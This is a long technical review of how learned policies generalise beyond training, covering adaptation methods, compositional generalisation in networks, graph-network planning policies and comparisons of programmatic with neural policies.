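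Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and co-authors introduced for legged robots in 2021, adapts the robot's behaviour within one episode. The method first trains a policy under domain randomisation and gives it a compact description of hidden settings such as friction and load. A real robot cannot measure these settings directly, so a second network learns to estimate the description from the robot's recent states and actions. If the legs slip more than usual, for example, the estimate changes and the policy adjusts the gait.

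Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, use prediction errors to correct such an estimate. Their method, SCOUT, stores its belief about the hidden properties as a list of numbers, *q*. Both a policy and a model that predicts the outcome of each action use *q*. Suppose the robot lifts a bar near the middle and the left end drops. If the model predicted that the bar would stay level, the method adjusts *q* to reduce the error over all attempts so far:

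*q* ← *q* − α · (gradient of the prediction error with respect to *q*),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The networks themselves do not change. During training, the method makes these adjustments and then checks whether the policy chooses the right next action, so it learns a form of *q* in which better predictions also lead to better actions.

One test used doors that look the same but open in different ways, by pushing or pulling on the left or right. The robot had 20 steps to open each door fully.

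| Method | Success | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without adaptation | 61% | 0.002 s |
| Policy that receives its earlier attempts as input | 68% | 0.004 s |
| Slower policy that proposes 20 actions, with a network to choose among them | 84% | 1.876 s |
| SCOUT, one adjustment of *q* | 83% | 0.012 s |
| SCOUT, five adjustments of *q* | 97% | 0.052 s |

SCOUT performs a short optimisation before acting, so it is no longer strictly a fast policy. It takes 0.05 seconds, which is 26 times as long as the policy without adaptation but still short enough for many tasks. In a test with a real bar whose weight was at the left end, a robot needed an average of 2.9 attempts to push the bar correctly with SCOUT, compared with 6.1 without adaptation.

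Li and colleagues also tested property values that were absent from training. They divided each property's range into five segments, trained on the first, third and fifth, and tested on the other two. When sliding a brick with unfamiliar friction, the robot needed 3.4 attempts, about as many as with familiar friction (3.1). When picking up a bar with an unfamiliar centre of mass, it needed 4.6 attempts, compared with 2.3 for a familiar one. The policy without adaptation needed 5.0, even though its training had covered the full range. All the new values lay between trained ones, so the test required interpolation but not extrapolation.

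### How far a wider distribution can take a policy

One view of these results is that generalisation depends mainly on training in enough environments. CoinRun policies stopped overfitting once they had thousands of levels, and the drone policy went from failing on every new track to completing most of them. *RLVE* (2025) found a similar trend in four language models trained on growing collections of automatically checkable problems. Each larger collection improved results on 50 held-out types of problem. Since a single type can supply unlimited data, the paper concludes that more data alone is not enough and that the number of types matters.

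The opposing view is that wider training only moves the boundary beyond which a policy fails. Kirk and colleagues argue that a policy can learn to handle a factor if that factor varies in training and its test values are not far from the training values, but that nobody can expect the policy to generalise to arbitrary contexts. The failure on LIBERO's unseen tasks fits this view. So does the drone evidence, since nobody has yet shown that the drone policy can handle anything its track generator leaves out.

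Extending the range of conditions a policy can handle can also require many more training environments. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), increasing the number of environments from 100 to 10,000 raised a robot's success under changed camera views from 27% to 43%, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, reaching 90% would take nearly a further millionfold increase. Varying each recorded state more was more efficient. With 10,000 environments, going from 5 to 20 variations per state raised success from 38% to 48%.

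The second view is closer to the evidence, but the boundary need not lie exactly at the edge of the training data. Korniak and colleagues' robot learned to pick up knives by practising with other objects, and the legged robots crossed some types of terrain that they had not trained on. In both cases, the new task required a skill that training had also required. Wider training is therefore a good choice when engineers know what will vary and can simulate it, as with race tracks. It is less promising when they cannot anticipate the change, or when there are too many combinations to sample.

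## Recombining known parts through data coverage and network structure

When there are too many combinations of known parts to sample them all, a policy has to generalise to the rest from the ones it was trained on. Most of the controlled evidence on when networks can do this comes from text and image tasks, where researchers know exactly which combinations the training data contained.

### SCAN and meta-learning

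In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, then the standard choice for text, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got over 99% of the rest right. In another test, the training data included many longer commands such as "walk twice", but "jump" appeared only on its own. The networks got only about 1% of the longer commands with "jump" right. When "turn left" was the command that appeared only on its own, the networks got about 90% of the longer commands containing it right, probably because the turning action also occurs in commands such as "walk left".

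In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results with meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a long series of small puzzles called episodes, each with its own invented language. The examples in one episode might show that "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue circle and "dax fep" three red circles. The network must work out that "lug fep" means three blue circles. The next episode gives the words new meanings, so the network has to infer them from the new examples and recombine the words instead of relying on memorised meanings.

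On a test of this kind, people and the network both gave the systematic answer about 80% of the time, and the network made some of the same mistakes as people. With similar training, its error rate on SCAN's new word combinations was below 1%. But it failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than those in training, and on new sentence structures in another benchmark. The network learned the kind of recombination it practised in the training episodes, but not other kinds.

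### Filling in missing pairs by addition

A network can need surprisingly few combinations if it represents them in the right way. Inside an image network, each picture becomes a list of numbers, *z*. The representation is additive if each property contributes its own list and the network sums them:

*z*(colour, shape) = *a*(colour) + *b*(shape)

Suppose there are 10 colours and 10 shapes, which make 100 pairs. The training data contains red in all 10 shapes and circles in all 10 colours. That makes 19 pairs, because the red circle belongs to both groups. The representation of a blue star, which is not among them, follows from three that are:

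*z*(blue, star) = *z*(blue, circle) + *z*(red, star) − *z*(red, circle)

If the first number in the list is 7 for the blue circle, 8 for the red star and 5 for the red circle, it must be 7 + 8 − 5 = 10 for the blue star. The same calculation works for all 81 missing pairs.

Only some sets of 19 pairs are enough. If each colour and each shape is a dot, and each pair in the training data is a line between two dots, the lines must connect all 20 dots into one graph, which takes at least 19 lines. If five of the colours appear only with five of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, training can cover 50 pairs, but the graph splits into two halves. Adding 3 to the value of every colour in the first half and subtracting 3 from the value of every shape in it would not change the sum for any training pair. It would, however, raise the sum by 3 for any pair that joins a colour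 from the first half to a shape from the second. The data therefore leaves the sums for the other 50 pairs undetermined, however many pictures of the training pairs it contains.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove that two combinations per value are enough for an additive representation. They also assume that the lists for colours and shapes differ enough for a linear classifier to tell them apart. For 10 colours and 10 shapes, they use 20 pairs arranged in a closed loop. They treat all 20 as independent; the last pair follows from the other 19, but this does not affect the result.

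The saving grows with the number of properties. For *k* properties with *n* values each, the minimum is 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) combinations, so three properties with 10 values each need only 28 of 1,000 combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) credit this result to Mahajan and co-authors in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*.

The 2026 paper also proves a converse for properties with two values each. Suppose a linear classifier, trained in the standard way on the network's representations, gets every combination right and gives the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it trained on. The representation must then be additive, and changes in different properties must shift it in perpendicular directions. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation.

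For the fetching robot with 10 types of object and 10 positions, the 30 familiar pairs could therefore be enough to recognise the other 70, if the familiar pairs form a connected graph. Acting on the new pairs may be harder, because a kettle on the top shelf may need a grip that the robot has not used for kettles on the counter or plates on the top shelf. Adding familiar parts together would not produce that grip. A world model has the same difficulty in predicting how a new combination will behave.

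### More combinations or more pictures

In practice, networks do not learn an additive representation from 19% of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on pictures that varied in two labelled properties. With three values per property, quadrupling the number of pictures hardly helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones.

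Adding combinations helped far more. On handwritten digits in 10 colours, the network trained on 40 of the 100 digit-colour combinations got 66.0% right on unseen ones. Training on 80 combinations raised this to 95.1%, with 60,000 pictures in both cases.

The representations changed along with the scores. When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, the networks relied on misleading features and did no better than chance on unseen pairs. At intermediate coverage, one could read both properties from the representation, but the representation was not clearly additive. It became strongly additive only above about 75% coverage. These results are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

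Large pre-trained networks do better. CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, and DINO learned from pictures without labels. Uselis and colleagues treated each representation as a sum of parts, one for each property value, and estimated the parts from two combinations per value. No model was perfect, but the best exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every dataset. CLIP was better with colour, while DINOv2, a later version of DINO, was better with shape, size and orientation.

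They also trained small classifiers on the networks' representations without assuming that the representations were additive. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on different shares of the shape-colour combinations in a set of abstract figures with 14 shapes and 14 colours.

| Pre-trained network | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
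| DINO, large vision transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Pre-training therefore reduces the need for varied combinations but does not remove it. This may be because many plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", are rare or absent even in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

The 2026 study measured how additive such representations are on a scale where 1 means perfectly additive. CLIP, DINO and similar networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Networks with higher scores were also more accurate on unseen combinations. Uselis and colleagues found this correlation across existing networks, but did not test whether making a network more additive improves its accuracy.

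### Which training tasks are enough

The connected graph has a counterpart for tasks built from skills. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, studied a "teacher" network that produces each task by mixing a few of its modules, which are sets of network weights. A "student" network sees examples of the tasks but not which modules produced them. They identify two conditions on the training tasks:

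- **Compositional support:** every module occurs in at least one training task.
- **Connected support:** no group of modules occurs only in isolation from the rest.

In one example, the teacher has six modules and each task mixes two. The student trains on tasks that mix modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. These tasks cover every module, but the student will probably fail on a mixture of 1 and 6, because it can arrange its internal units in one order for modules 1 to 3 and in another for modules 4 to 6, and no training task reveals the mismatch. Adding tasks that mix modules 3 and 4 fixes this. A student that fits all five kinds of task perfectly can handle any mixture of the six modules.

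The number of training tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible mixtures grows exponentially. The guarantee holds only if the student has the same structure and size as the teacher. A student with too many modules could use a separate one for each training task and learn nothing about what the tasks share. In experiments that included policies for combined goals, Schug and colleagues found that modular networks generalised to new mixtures and ordinary networks did not.

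Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, later got ordinary networks to generalise compositionally too. They used the same kind of teacher, and gave a plain multilayer network a description of each task along with the input. The network did better on held-out tasks as they increased its size and the number of distinct training tasks. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They found the same pattern for policies in a grid world where each task combined several rewards.

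The form of the task description mattered little once the network was large enough. Redhardt and colleagues tried six forms, including written instructions and sets of examples, in a setup with 16 modules and three per task. The score on held-out tasks (R², where 1 is perfect) was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six.

The choice of training tasks mattered much more. Performance fell when a module was missing from training or when the modules split into unconnected groups. It also fell when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common. For a household robot, this suggests that having thousands of extra recordings of mugs hurts performance less than having only a handful of recordings of teapots.

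Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate all the mixtures with a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. They suggest that training tends to favour simple solutions, but do not prove that it will find this general one.

Redhardt and colleagues scaled the number of different tasks, while Uselis and colleagues found that adding pictures of the same few combinations did not help. The two results are compatible, and both favour variety. The difference between adding variety and adding more of the same may also help explain some older, discouraging results on language. *-CFQ* (2020) found that larger training sets helped with new combinations but that these remained difficult at every size tested. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes 2022 work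 by Qiu and co-authors on turning sentences into formal queries, in which making a fine-tuned language model larger generally either did not improve its performance on new combinations or made it worse.

Redhardt and colleagues ran all their scaling experiments on artificial tasks, because controlling which combinations appear requires knowing how the data were generated. They point out that this is usually unknown for real data, so it remains unclear which datasets would be sufficient.

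### Building the parts into the network

Engineers can also divide a network into modules in advance. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) shows that two linear modules generalise systematically if one handles only the parts of the input and output that recombine, and the other handles everything else. If the division is incomplete, the rest of the input can still interfere.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tested networks on functions that process two inputs separately, add the results and then transform the sum. A network with a separate block for each input generalised to combinations outside its training range, because each block had learned the right function of its own input.

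Both designs work because the division in the network matches the division in the problem. Training alone does not reliably find such a division. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looked for groups of weights with a specific function in ordinary networks, and found that these groups did not tend to support compositional solutions. Redhardt and colleagues later showed that enough varied tasks can make up for the lack of built-in modules, although they too found that the architecture affects how much data a network needs.

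### Different sequences with the same result

A test can also make a network look more systematic than it is. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, showed how this happens when tasks are sequences of simple functions. Three of their functions act on strings of letters. *Sort* puts the letters in alphabetical order, *filter* keeps only the vowels, and *mode* returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one in a tie.

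For the string "banana", filtering for vowels gives "aaa", taking the mode gives "a", and sorting leaves "a". Taking the mode first, then sorting and filtering, also gives "a". The two sequences agree on every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, so a network that has learned one can answer correctly for the other on such strings without understanding how the functions combine. On "bubble", the first sequence gives "e" and the second gives nothing.

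Pruthi and colleagues call sequences with the same overall effect composition equivalent. They measure how much a test depends on this with the share

δ = (test sequences with an equivalent in training) / (all test sequences).

If 150 of 200 test sequences have an equivalent in training, δ is 0.75, and only a quarter of the test sequences require a new function. Because equivalence can be partial, two sequences were linked if their outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs, and all sequences joined by such links were treated as one class.

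Small transformers were trained in two ways. "Direct" models learned only from the final output, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write out the result of each function. The table shows how the accuracy of direct models on new sequences of six functions depended on δ.

| Share of test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
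| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The near-zero score depends on the strict 1% threshold. When Pruthi and colleagues linked only sequences that agreed on at least 95% of inputs, direct models scored 84% with no equivalents in training. They attribute part of this score to weaker equivalences that the higher threshold did not count. Holding out whole classes probably also changed which endings the models had seen in training, because sequences in the same class often ended with the same functions.

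A second set of functions, made up of six random ciphers, avoids both problems. Each cipher replaces every letter with another according to a fixed table. Applying the ciphers in a different order almost always gives a different overall cipher, and Pruthi and colleagues found no two equivalent sequences. They trained on a random 80% of the sequences. Direct models learned the training sequences perfectly and handled new strings well, but their accuracy on the remaining sequences was zero, even for sequences of only two ciphers. A network with four times as many layers showed the same pattern, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

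Adding a function that does nothing raised the accuracy of direct models from zero to nearly 100%. With this function included, many test sequences differed from a training sequence only in where the function appeared. Researchers often use such functions as padding to give all sequences the same length, so a formatting choice that looks harmless can make a model appear to generalise.

Direct models, like fast policies, answer without writing out intermediate results. Redhardt and colleagues' networks also answered in one pass and did recombine parts, so the direct models' failure does not show that fast policies can't. One likely reason for the difference is that Redhardt and colleagues' tasks add modules together, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' tasks feed the result of one function into the next. To do this, a direct model must work out the intermediate result internally and have the second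 function available at that point. Pruthi and colleagues also had only six ciphers, which allow at most 720 orders, while Redhardt and colleagues could draw on many more tasks.

### When functions appear in new places

Step-by-step models have limits too. Pruthi and colleagues use two measures of how far the use of each function differs between training and test. Both rely on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

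*D*(test ‖ train) = Σ *P*_test · log(*P*_test / *P*_train)

The first measure compares how often each function occurs at each position in training and test sequences, and averages the divergence over the positions. The second compares how often each pair of functions occurs side by side. Suppose there are only two functions, and *sort* comes first in 10% of training sequences but 50% of test sequences. The divergence for the first position is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the frequencies matched, and infinite if *sort* never came first in training.

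As the divergence by position grew, the accuracy of both direct and step-by-step models fell steadily on string functions and ciphers. Changes in neighbouring pairs also hurt performance on string functions, but they hurt performance on ciphers only when some pairs were missing from training. Part of the decline on string functions came from having fewer distinct training sequences. When Pruthi and colleagues controlled for this, the effect of position shrank but remained. SCAN's "jump" test is an extreme case of such a shift, because "jump" never appeared next to another word in training.

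Equivalence can also undermine step-by-step training. On the string functions, models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate ones, which means they had found a shortcut. With the ciphers, where no such shortcut exists, the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole chain of steps. Reinforcement learning can also train language models on multi-step tasks, but rewarding only the final answer would not expose these shortcuts.

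### A test with real programs

Pruthi and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They used a task from the benchmark LiveCodeBench in which the model predicts what a program will output. The benchmark contains several programs for the same problem, written by different people, which make natural sets of equivalents. The researchers picked nine problems with six programs each and fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size. These sets included four of the six programs for none, five or all nine of the problems.

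Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problem, but only a little over the original model when it didn't. Replacing function names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't just recognising names. It may have learned what each problem requires and predicted the output from that, without following the new program line by line.

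This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ciphers. The programs differed in many uncontrolled ways, and accuracy on a few problems improved even without equivalents in training. Pruthi and colleagues also could not inspect the model's original training data. They assumed it did not include this task, and checked this by measuring the model's performance before fine-tuning.

### What a convincing test requires

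Many published claims of systematic generalisation rest on a random split of combinations and count a combination as new if that exact combination was absent from training. The cipher results show that absence from training is not enough. Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a sequence as new only if its overall effect differs from that of every training sequence. By this standard, a high score from a model that gives only final answers is weak evidence unless researchers have also checked the training set for sequences with the same effect.

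Robot tests can have the same flaw. "Put the mug on the table, then the plate" leads to the same arrangement as the reverse order, so a robot can ignore the new order and still pass a test that checks only the final arrangement.

Published failures need similarly careful interpretation. If the training combinations fall into unconnected groups, or a part is missing altogether, the data may not determine the right answer, in which case no network could find it except by luck or prior knowledge. Such a failure is weak evidence about the network, and much less informative than a failure on connected, well-covered data, like that of the direct models on ciphers.

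A good test starts with the training set. Researchers should confirm that every part occurs often enough and that the parts are connected, then report how far their positions and neighbours differ in the test. They should run the combinations on many inputs to find any that give the same outputs, and report separate scores for test cases with and without such equivalents. To separate the effects of variety and volume, they can change the number of combinations while keeping the number of examples fixed. Where a task has intermediate results, checking them can also expose shortcuts.

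Outsiders can't do most of this for a model whose training data they don't know. A failure on a simple new combination still counts against such a model, but a success may come from an equivalent in the training data. Disguising familiar tasks doesn't solve the problem, as the renamed functions in LiveCodeBench show. A better option is to generate new rules at random for each test, such as ciphers or the invented languages of Lake and Baroni's episodes, and explain them in the prompt. Success would then be good evidence that the model can recombine rules it has just been given, though it would not show that the model can recombine what it learned in training, as a robot must when it finds a familiar kettle on an unfamiliar shelf.

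## Policies defined over objects and relations, and policies written as programs

A policy may also be given an instance larger than any in its training, such as a request for twelve objects after training with at most three. Many policies can't accept such an instance because their networks have a fixed number of inputs and outputs. A policy can avoid this limit if it works with objects and the relations between them, or if it is a program with loops and conditions.

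### Domains, instances and named actions

Classical planning, a formal method for finding sequences of actions, describes a problem in two parts. The domain contains predicates, such as clear(*x*) (nothing is on *x*) and on(*x*, *y*), and general descriptions of the actions. The instance lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, the objects are blocks and the goal is a set of towers. Stacking *x* on *y* requires *x* to be on the table and both blocks to be clear. Afterwards, on(*x*, *y*) is true and clear(*y*) is false. A statement about particular objects, such as on(A, B), is called an atom, and a state is the set of atoms that are true.

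Generalised planning is the search for one policy that solves every instance of a domain. *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026) gives a simple one for Blocksworld, which is to move all the blocks to the table and then build the towers from the bottom up.

A policy over named actions cannot represent this rule for every instance. With 7 blocks there are 42 actions of the form "stack A on B", and with 17 blocks there are 272. A network built for 7 blocks with one output per action has no outputs for actions involving an eighth block. The names also have no fixed meaning across instances, since stacking A on B may be right in one instance and wrong in the next. Geffner and Bonet note a similar limit in a 2024 transformer by Rossetti and co-authors that writes plans as text. Its vocabulary fixes the maximum number of objects before training.

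### Judging transitions instead of actions

The predicates stay the same in every instance, so a policy can use them to judge the result of an action. It classifies the transition to each possible next state as good or bad, then takes a good one. In Blocksworld, a transition is good if it increases the number of well-placed blocks, meaning blocks that are in their goal position with only well-placed blocks below them. This test works for any number of blocks. When no such move is available, the policy needs another rule, such as moving a badly placed block to the table.

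A policy of this kind solves an instance if it always has a good transition available before the goal, never enters a state from which the goal is unreachable, and never returns to an earlier state. Geffner and Bonet show how to check this for an agent that collects rewards on a grid. Let *r* be the number of rewards left and *d* the distance to the nearest one. The policy has two rules:

- If *r* > 0 and *d* > 0, make a move that reduces *d*.
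- If *r* > 0 and *d* = 0, pick up the reward, which reduces *r*. The distance *d* may then increase.

No rule increases *r*, and *d* can increase only when *r* falls. The agent therefore can't get stuck in a loop, whatever the size of the grid.

Logical solvers can learn such rules from very small examples. A method that Francès, Bonet and Geffner published in 2021 generates a pool of candidate features, then searches for a few that separate good transitions from bad ones. For Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls to another room, it found a policy with four rules in about 2 seconds from a single instance. People can prove that such a policy is correct. But the search slows down as the pool and the examples grow, and learning to deliver packages on a 4 × 4 grid took 51 minutes. A later, faster method still failed on several domains, mostly because its features could not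 express what the policy needed.

### Learning the classifier with a graph network

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the pool of features with a graph neural network, which passes information between connected items. It processes a state as follows:

1. Each object starts with the same list of 64 numbers, all zero. The state includes the goal as extra atoms, such as on_G(A, B) for "A must end up on B".
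2. For every true atom, a small network takes the lists of the objects in that atom and produces a message for each of them. All atoms with the same predicate share one such network.
3. Each object combines its messages and updates its list. Steps 2 and 3 run 30 times with the same weights.
4. To score a transition from *s* to *s*′, another network compares each object's list in *s* with its list in *s*′. The results are summed over all objects, and a final network turns the sum into a score.

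The probability of each transition is then

π(*s*′ | *s*) = exp(score(*s*, *s*′)) / Σ exp(score(*s*, *s*″)),

where the sum covers every possible next state *s*″. More blocks mean more messages and a longer sum, but no new weights.

Training uses an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic *V*(*s*) estimates how many steps remain before the goal. After a transition from *s* to *s*′, the algorithm calculates

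δ = 1 + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

Suppose the critic expected 10 steps from *s* and expects 8 from *s*′. Ignoring the discount factor γ (0.999), δ is 1 + 8 − 10 = −1, so the move went one step better than expected. The algorithm lowers *V*(*s*) and makes the transition more likely. A positive δ raises *V*(*s*) and makes the transition less likely. An "all-actions" variant updates the policy using every possible next state rather than one sampled state.

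Ståhlberg and colleagues trained a separate policy for each domain, for up to six hours, on instances with at most 200,000 transitions. They drew a new random state for each update. Following the policy for several steps between draws, as is common in reinforcement learning, gave worse results. The table shows results for the all-actions variant when it always took the most probable transition to an unvisited state.

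| Domain | Training instances | Test instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Gripper | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 20 of 20 |
| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | Up to 8 floors, 5 passengers | Up to 59 floors, 29 passengers | 30 of 30 |
| Visitall (visit cells of a grid) | Up to 3 × 3 or 4 × 2 cells | 4 × 4 to 10 × 10 cells | 24 of 24 |
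| Reward (collect rewards among obstacles) | Grids 3–10 cells wide | Grids 15–25 cells wide | 12 of 15 |
| Grid (find keys and open doors) | Smaller instances | Larger instances | 11 of 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | Up to 4 nuts | Up to 12 nuts | 15 of 22 |
| Logistics (trucks and planes carry packages) | Smaller instances | Larger instances | 8 of 22 |

It also solved every test in two further domains, including Blocksworld with several towers and up to 20 blocks. The standard version, which samples one next state, solved only 16 of the 20 Gripper tests. The eight Logistics successes took 7,981 steps in total, compared with 125 for the shortest plans, so the policy mostly wandered until it reached the goal.

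### Why four domains were harder

In Logistics, the policy must determine whether a truck carrying a package is in the package's destination city. All cities start with the same list of numbers, and the network can distinguish objects only by their relations. It can detect that the truck is in some city and that the destination is in some city, but not always that they are in the same city. In logical terms, stating this property takes three variables, and networks of this type are limited to properties that can be stated with two variables plus counting.

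Ståhlberg and colleagues added an atom that states whether a package is in the right city. The policy then solved 91% of the Logistics tests, though its plans were about 4.5 times as long as the shortest. They also changed the training objective from reaching the goal in the fewest steps to reaching it without entering a cycle. With both changes, the policy solved every test, and its plans were only 11% longer than the shortest. They expected the same changes to work in Grid but could not generate enough suitable training instances.

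The failures in Reward were due to distance. Information moves by one relation per round, so after 30 rounds an agent cannot detect a reward more than 30 relations away. More rounds would extend the range, but any fixed number of rounds would be too few for a large enough grid. A policy that accepts instances of every size may therefore still fail on the largest ones.

In Spanner, an agent that walks past too many spanners can no longer finish. The network can represent the difference between such dead ends and other states, but training probably sampled too few dead ends. When Ståhlberg and colleagues calculated the critic's values exactly and stored them in a table, the policy solved all 22 tests. This method is practical only for small training instances.

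A more expressive network can remove some of the need for hand-made atoms. The network in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) stores a list of numbers for each pair of objects. Geffner and Bonet report that it solved 20 of 20 Logistics tests, compared with 10 for the original network, and 15 of 20 Grid tests, compared with 9. But it uses more memory, since 50 objects make 2,500 pairs. One version also did worse on Gripper, solving 11 of 18 tests where the original solved all 18.

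The original network is also weaker than its designers believed. *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C₂ Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) gives an example with two objects, *a* and *b*, and a single relation *q*. The goal is *q*(*a*, *b*) and *q*(*b*, *a*). In one state the goal is true, and in the other only *q*(*a*, *a*) and *q*(*b*, *b*) are true. Both objects start with identical lists, so they receive identical messages in both states, and the network can't distinguish the state where the goal has been reached from the one where it hasn't. Two variables are enough to express this difference, so the limit is stricter than the one described above. The example does not undermine the Blocksworld results, because no block can be on itself.

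### Optimality against generality

The change of objective in Logistics reflects a conflict between finding short plans and finding general policies. The simple Blocksworld rule solves every instance. A slightly better version leaves well-placed blocks alone and moves each misplaced block at most twice, once to the table and once to its final position. If the goal specifies a place for every block, any plan must move each misplaced block at least once, so this version never makes more than twice the minimum number of moves.

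Finding the minimum is much harder. Some blocks can go straight to their final position while others must first be put on the table, and the best choice depends on how all the towers block one another. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of blocks. A compact policy that decides quickly therefore can't be expected to find the minimum for every instance.

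Reinforcement learning usually rewards the shortest route, so on small training instances it can favour choices that save a step but follow no rule that works on larger ones. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, observed that methods aiming for optimal policies do not always produce general ones in domains where this happens.

The conflict does not always cause failure. In the 16 one-tower Blocksworld tests that an exact planner solved within ten minutes, the all-actions policy took 476 steps in total, which is the minimum. With several towers, it took 450 steps, and the minimum was 448. The exact planner did not finish the other tests in time, so the policy may have been further from the minimum there.

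A system can also give up optimality from the start. Moose, the planner described in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), solves one part of the goal at a time and turns each solution into general rules. Suppose a robot fetches a cake from the backyard and puts it down in the kitchen, where there is a dog. Working backwards, Moose keeps only the facts that each step needed. The last step gives the rule "if the robot holds an object at the object's destination, put it down". The last two steps together give "if the robot holds an object elsewhere, move to the destination and put it down". The rules don't mention the dog because no step depended on it, whereas a network trained on recordings might have used the dog as a shortcut.

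Moose outperformed existing planners by large margins on domains where finding a plan is easy but finding a shortest plan is hard. Its guarantee covers problems in which the parts of the goal can be achieved in any order without undoing one another. The guarantee does not cover building a tower, because a robot that puts block A on B before putting B on C must take A off again to move B.

### Whether programs generalise better

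The rules above are already close to programs, and several researchers have argued that policies written as programs generalise better than neural networks. Much of the evidence came from the car-racing simulator TORCS, used in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and an earlier paper by the same group. One program sets the accelerator by comparing the engine speed with a target, which is 0.44 (in scaled units) when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. Such programs completed laps on new tracks where neural policies crashed.

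In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (ICML 2026), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues attributed much of this advantage to differences in training. The detailed figures below come from a 2025 version of the study, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*.

In TORCS, they suspected that the programs generalised because they drove more slowly. The reward at each moment was

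β*v* cos θ − |*v* sin θ| − *v*|*d*|,

where *v* is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and *d* its distance from the centre line. Earlier work used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues reduced it to 0.5. For a car driving parallel to the track at *d* = 0.6, each unit of speed earns 0.4 under the old reward but costs 0.1 under the new one. Lap times in minutes and seconds were:

| Track | Program | Neural, β = 1 | Neural, β = 0.5 |
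|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 (76% of networks finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages include only networks that learned to complete their training track. This was 13 of 30 networks on G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 on Aalborg, so the two figures of 100% come from four networks. The cautious reward made generalisation possible, but training was still unreliable.

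In Karel, an agent moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The programs could check only the neighbouring cells, whereas one of the neural policies in the original comparison received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view plus its own last action. The last action matters because an agent on a staircase sees the same cells whether it is going up or down. All policies trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells. Their average returns on grids of 100 × 100 cells, where 1 is the maximum, were:

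| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with memory, nearby cells | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Simple network, nearby cells and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

An agent that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. In Harvester, none of the policies generalised to the larger grid.

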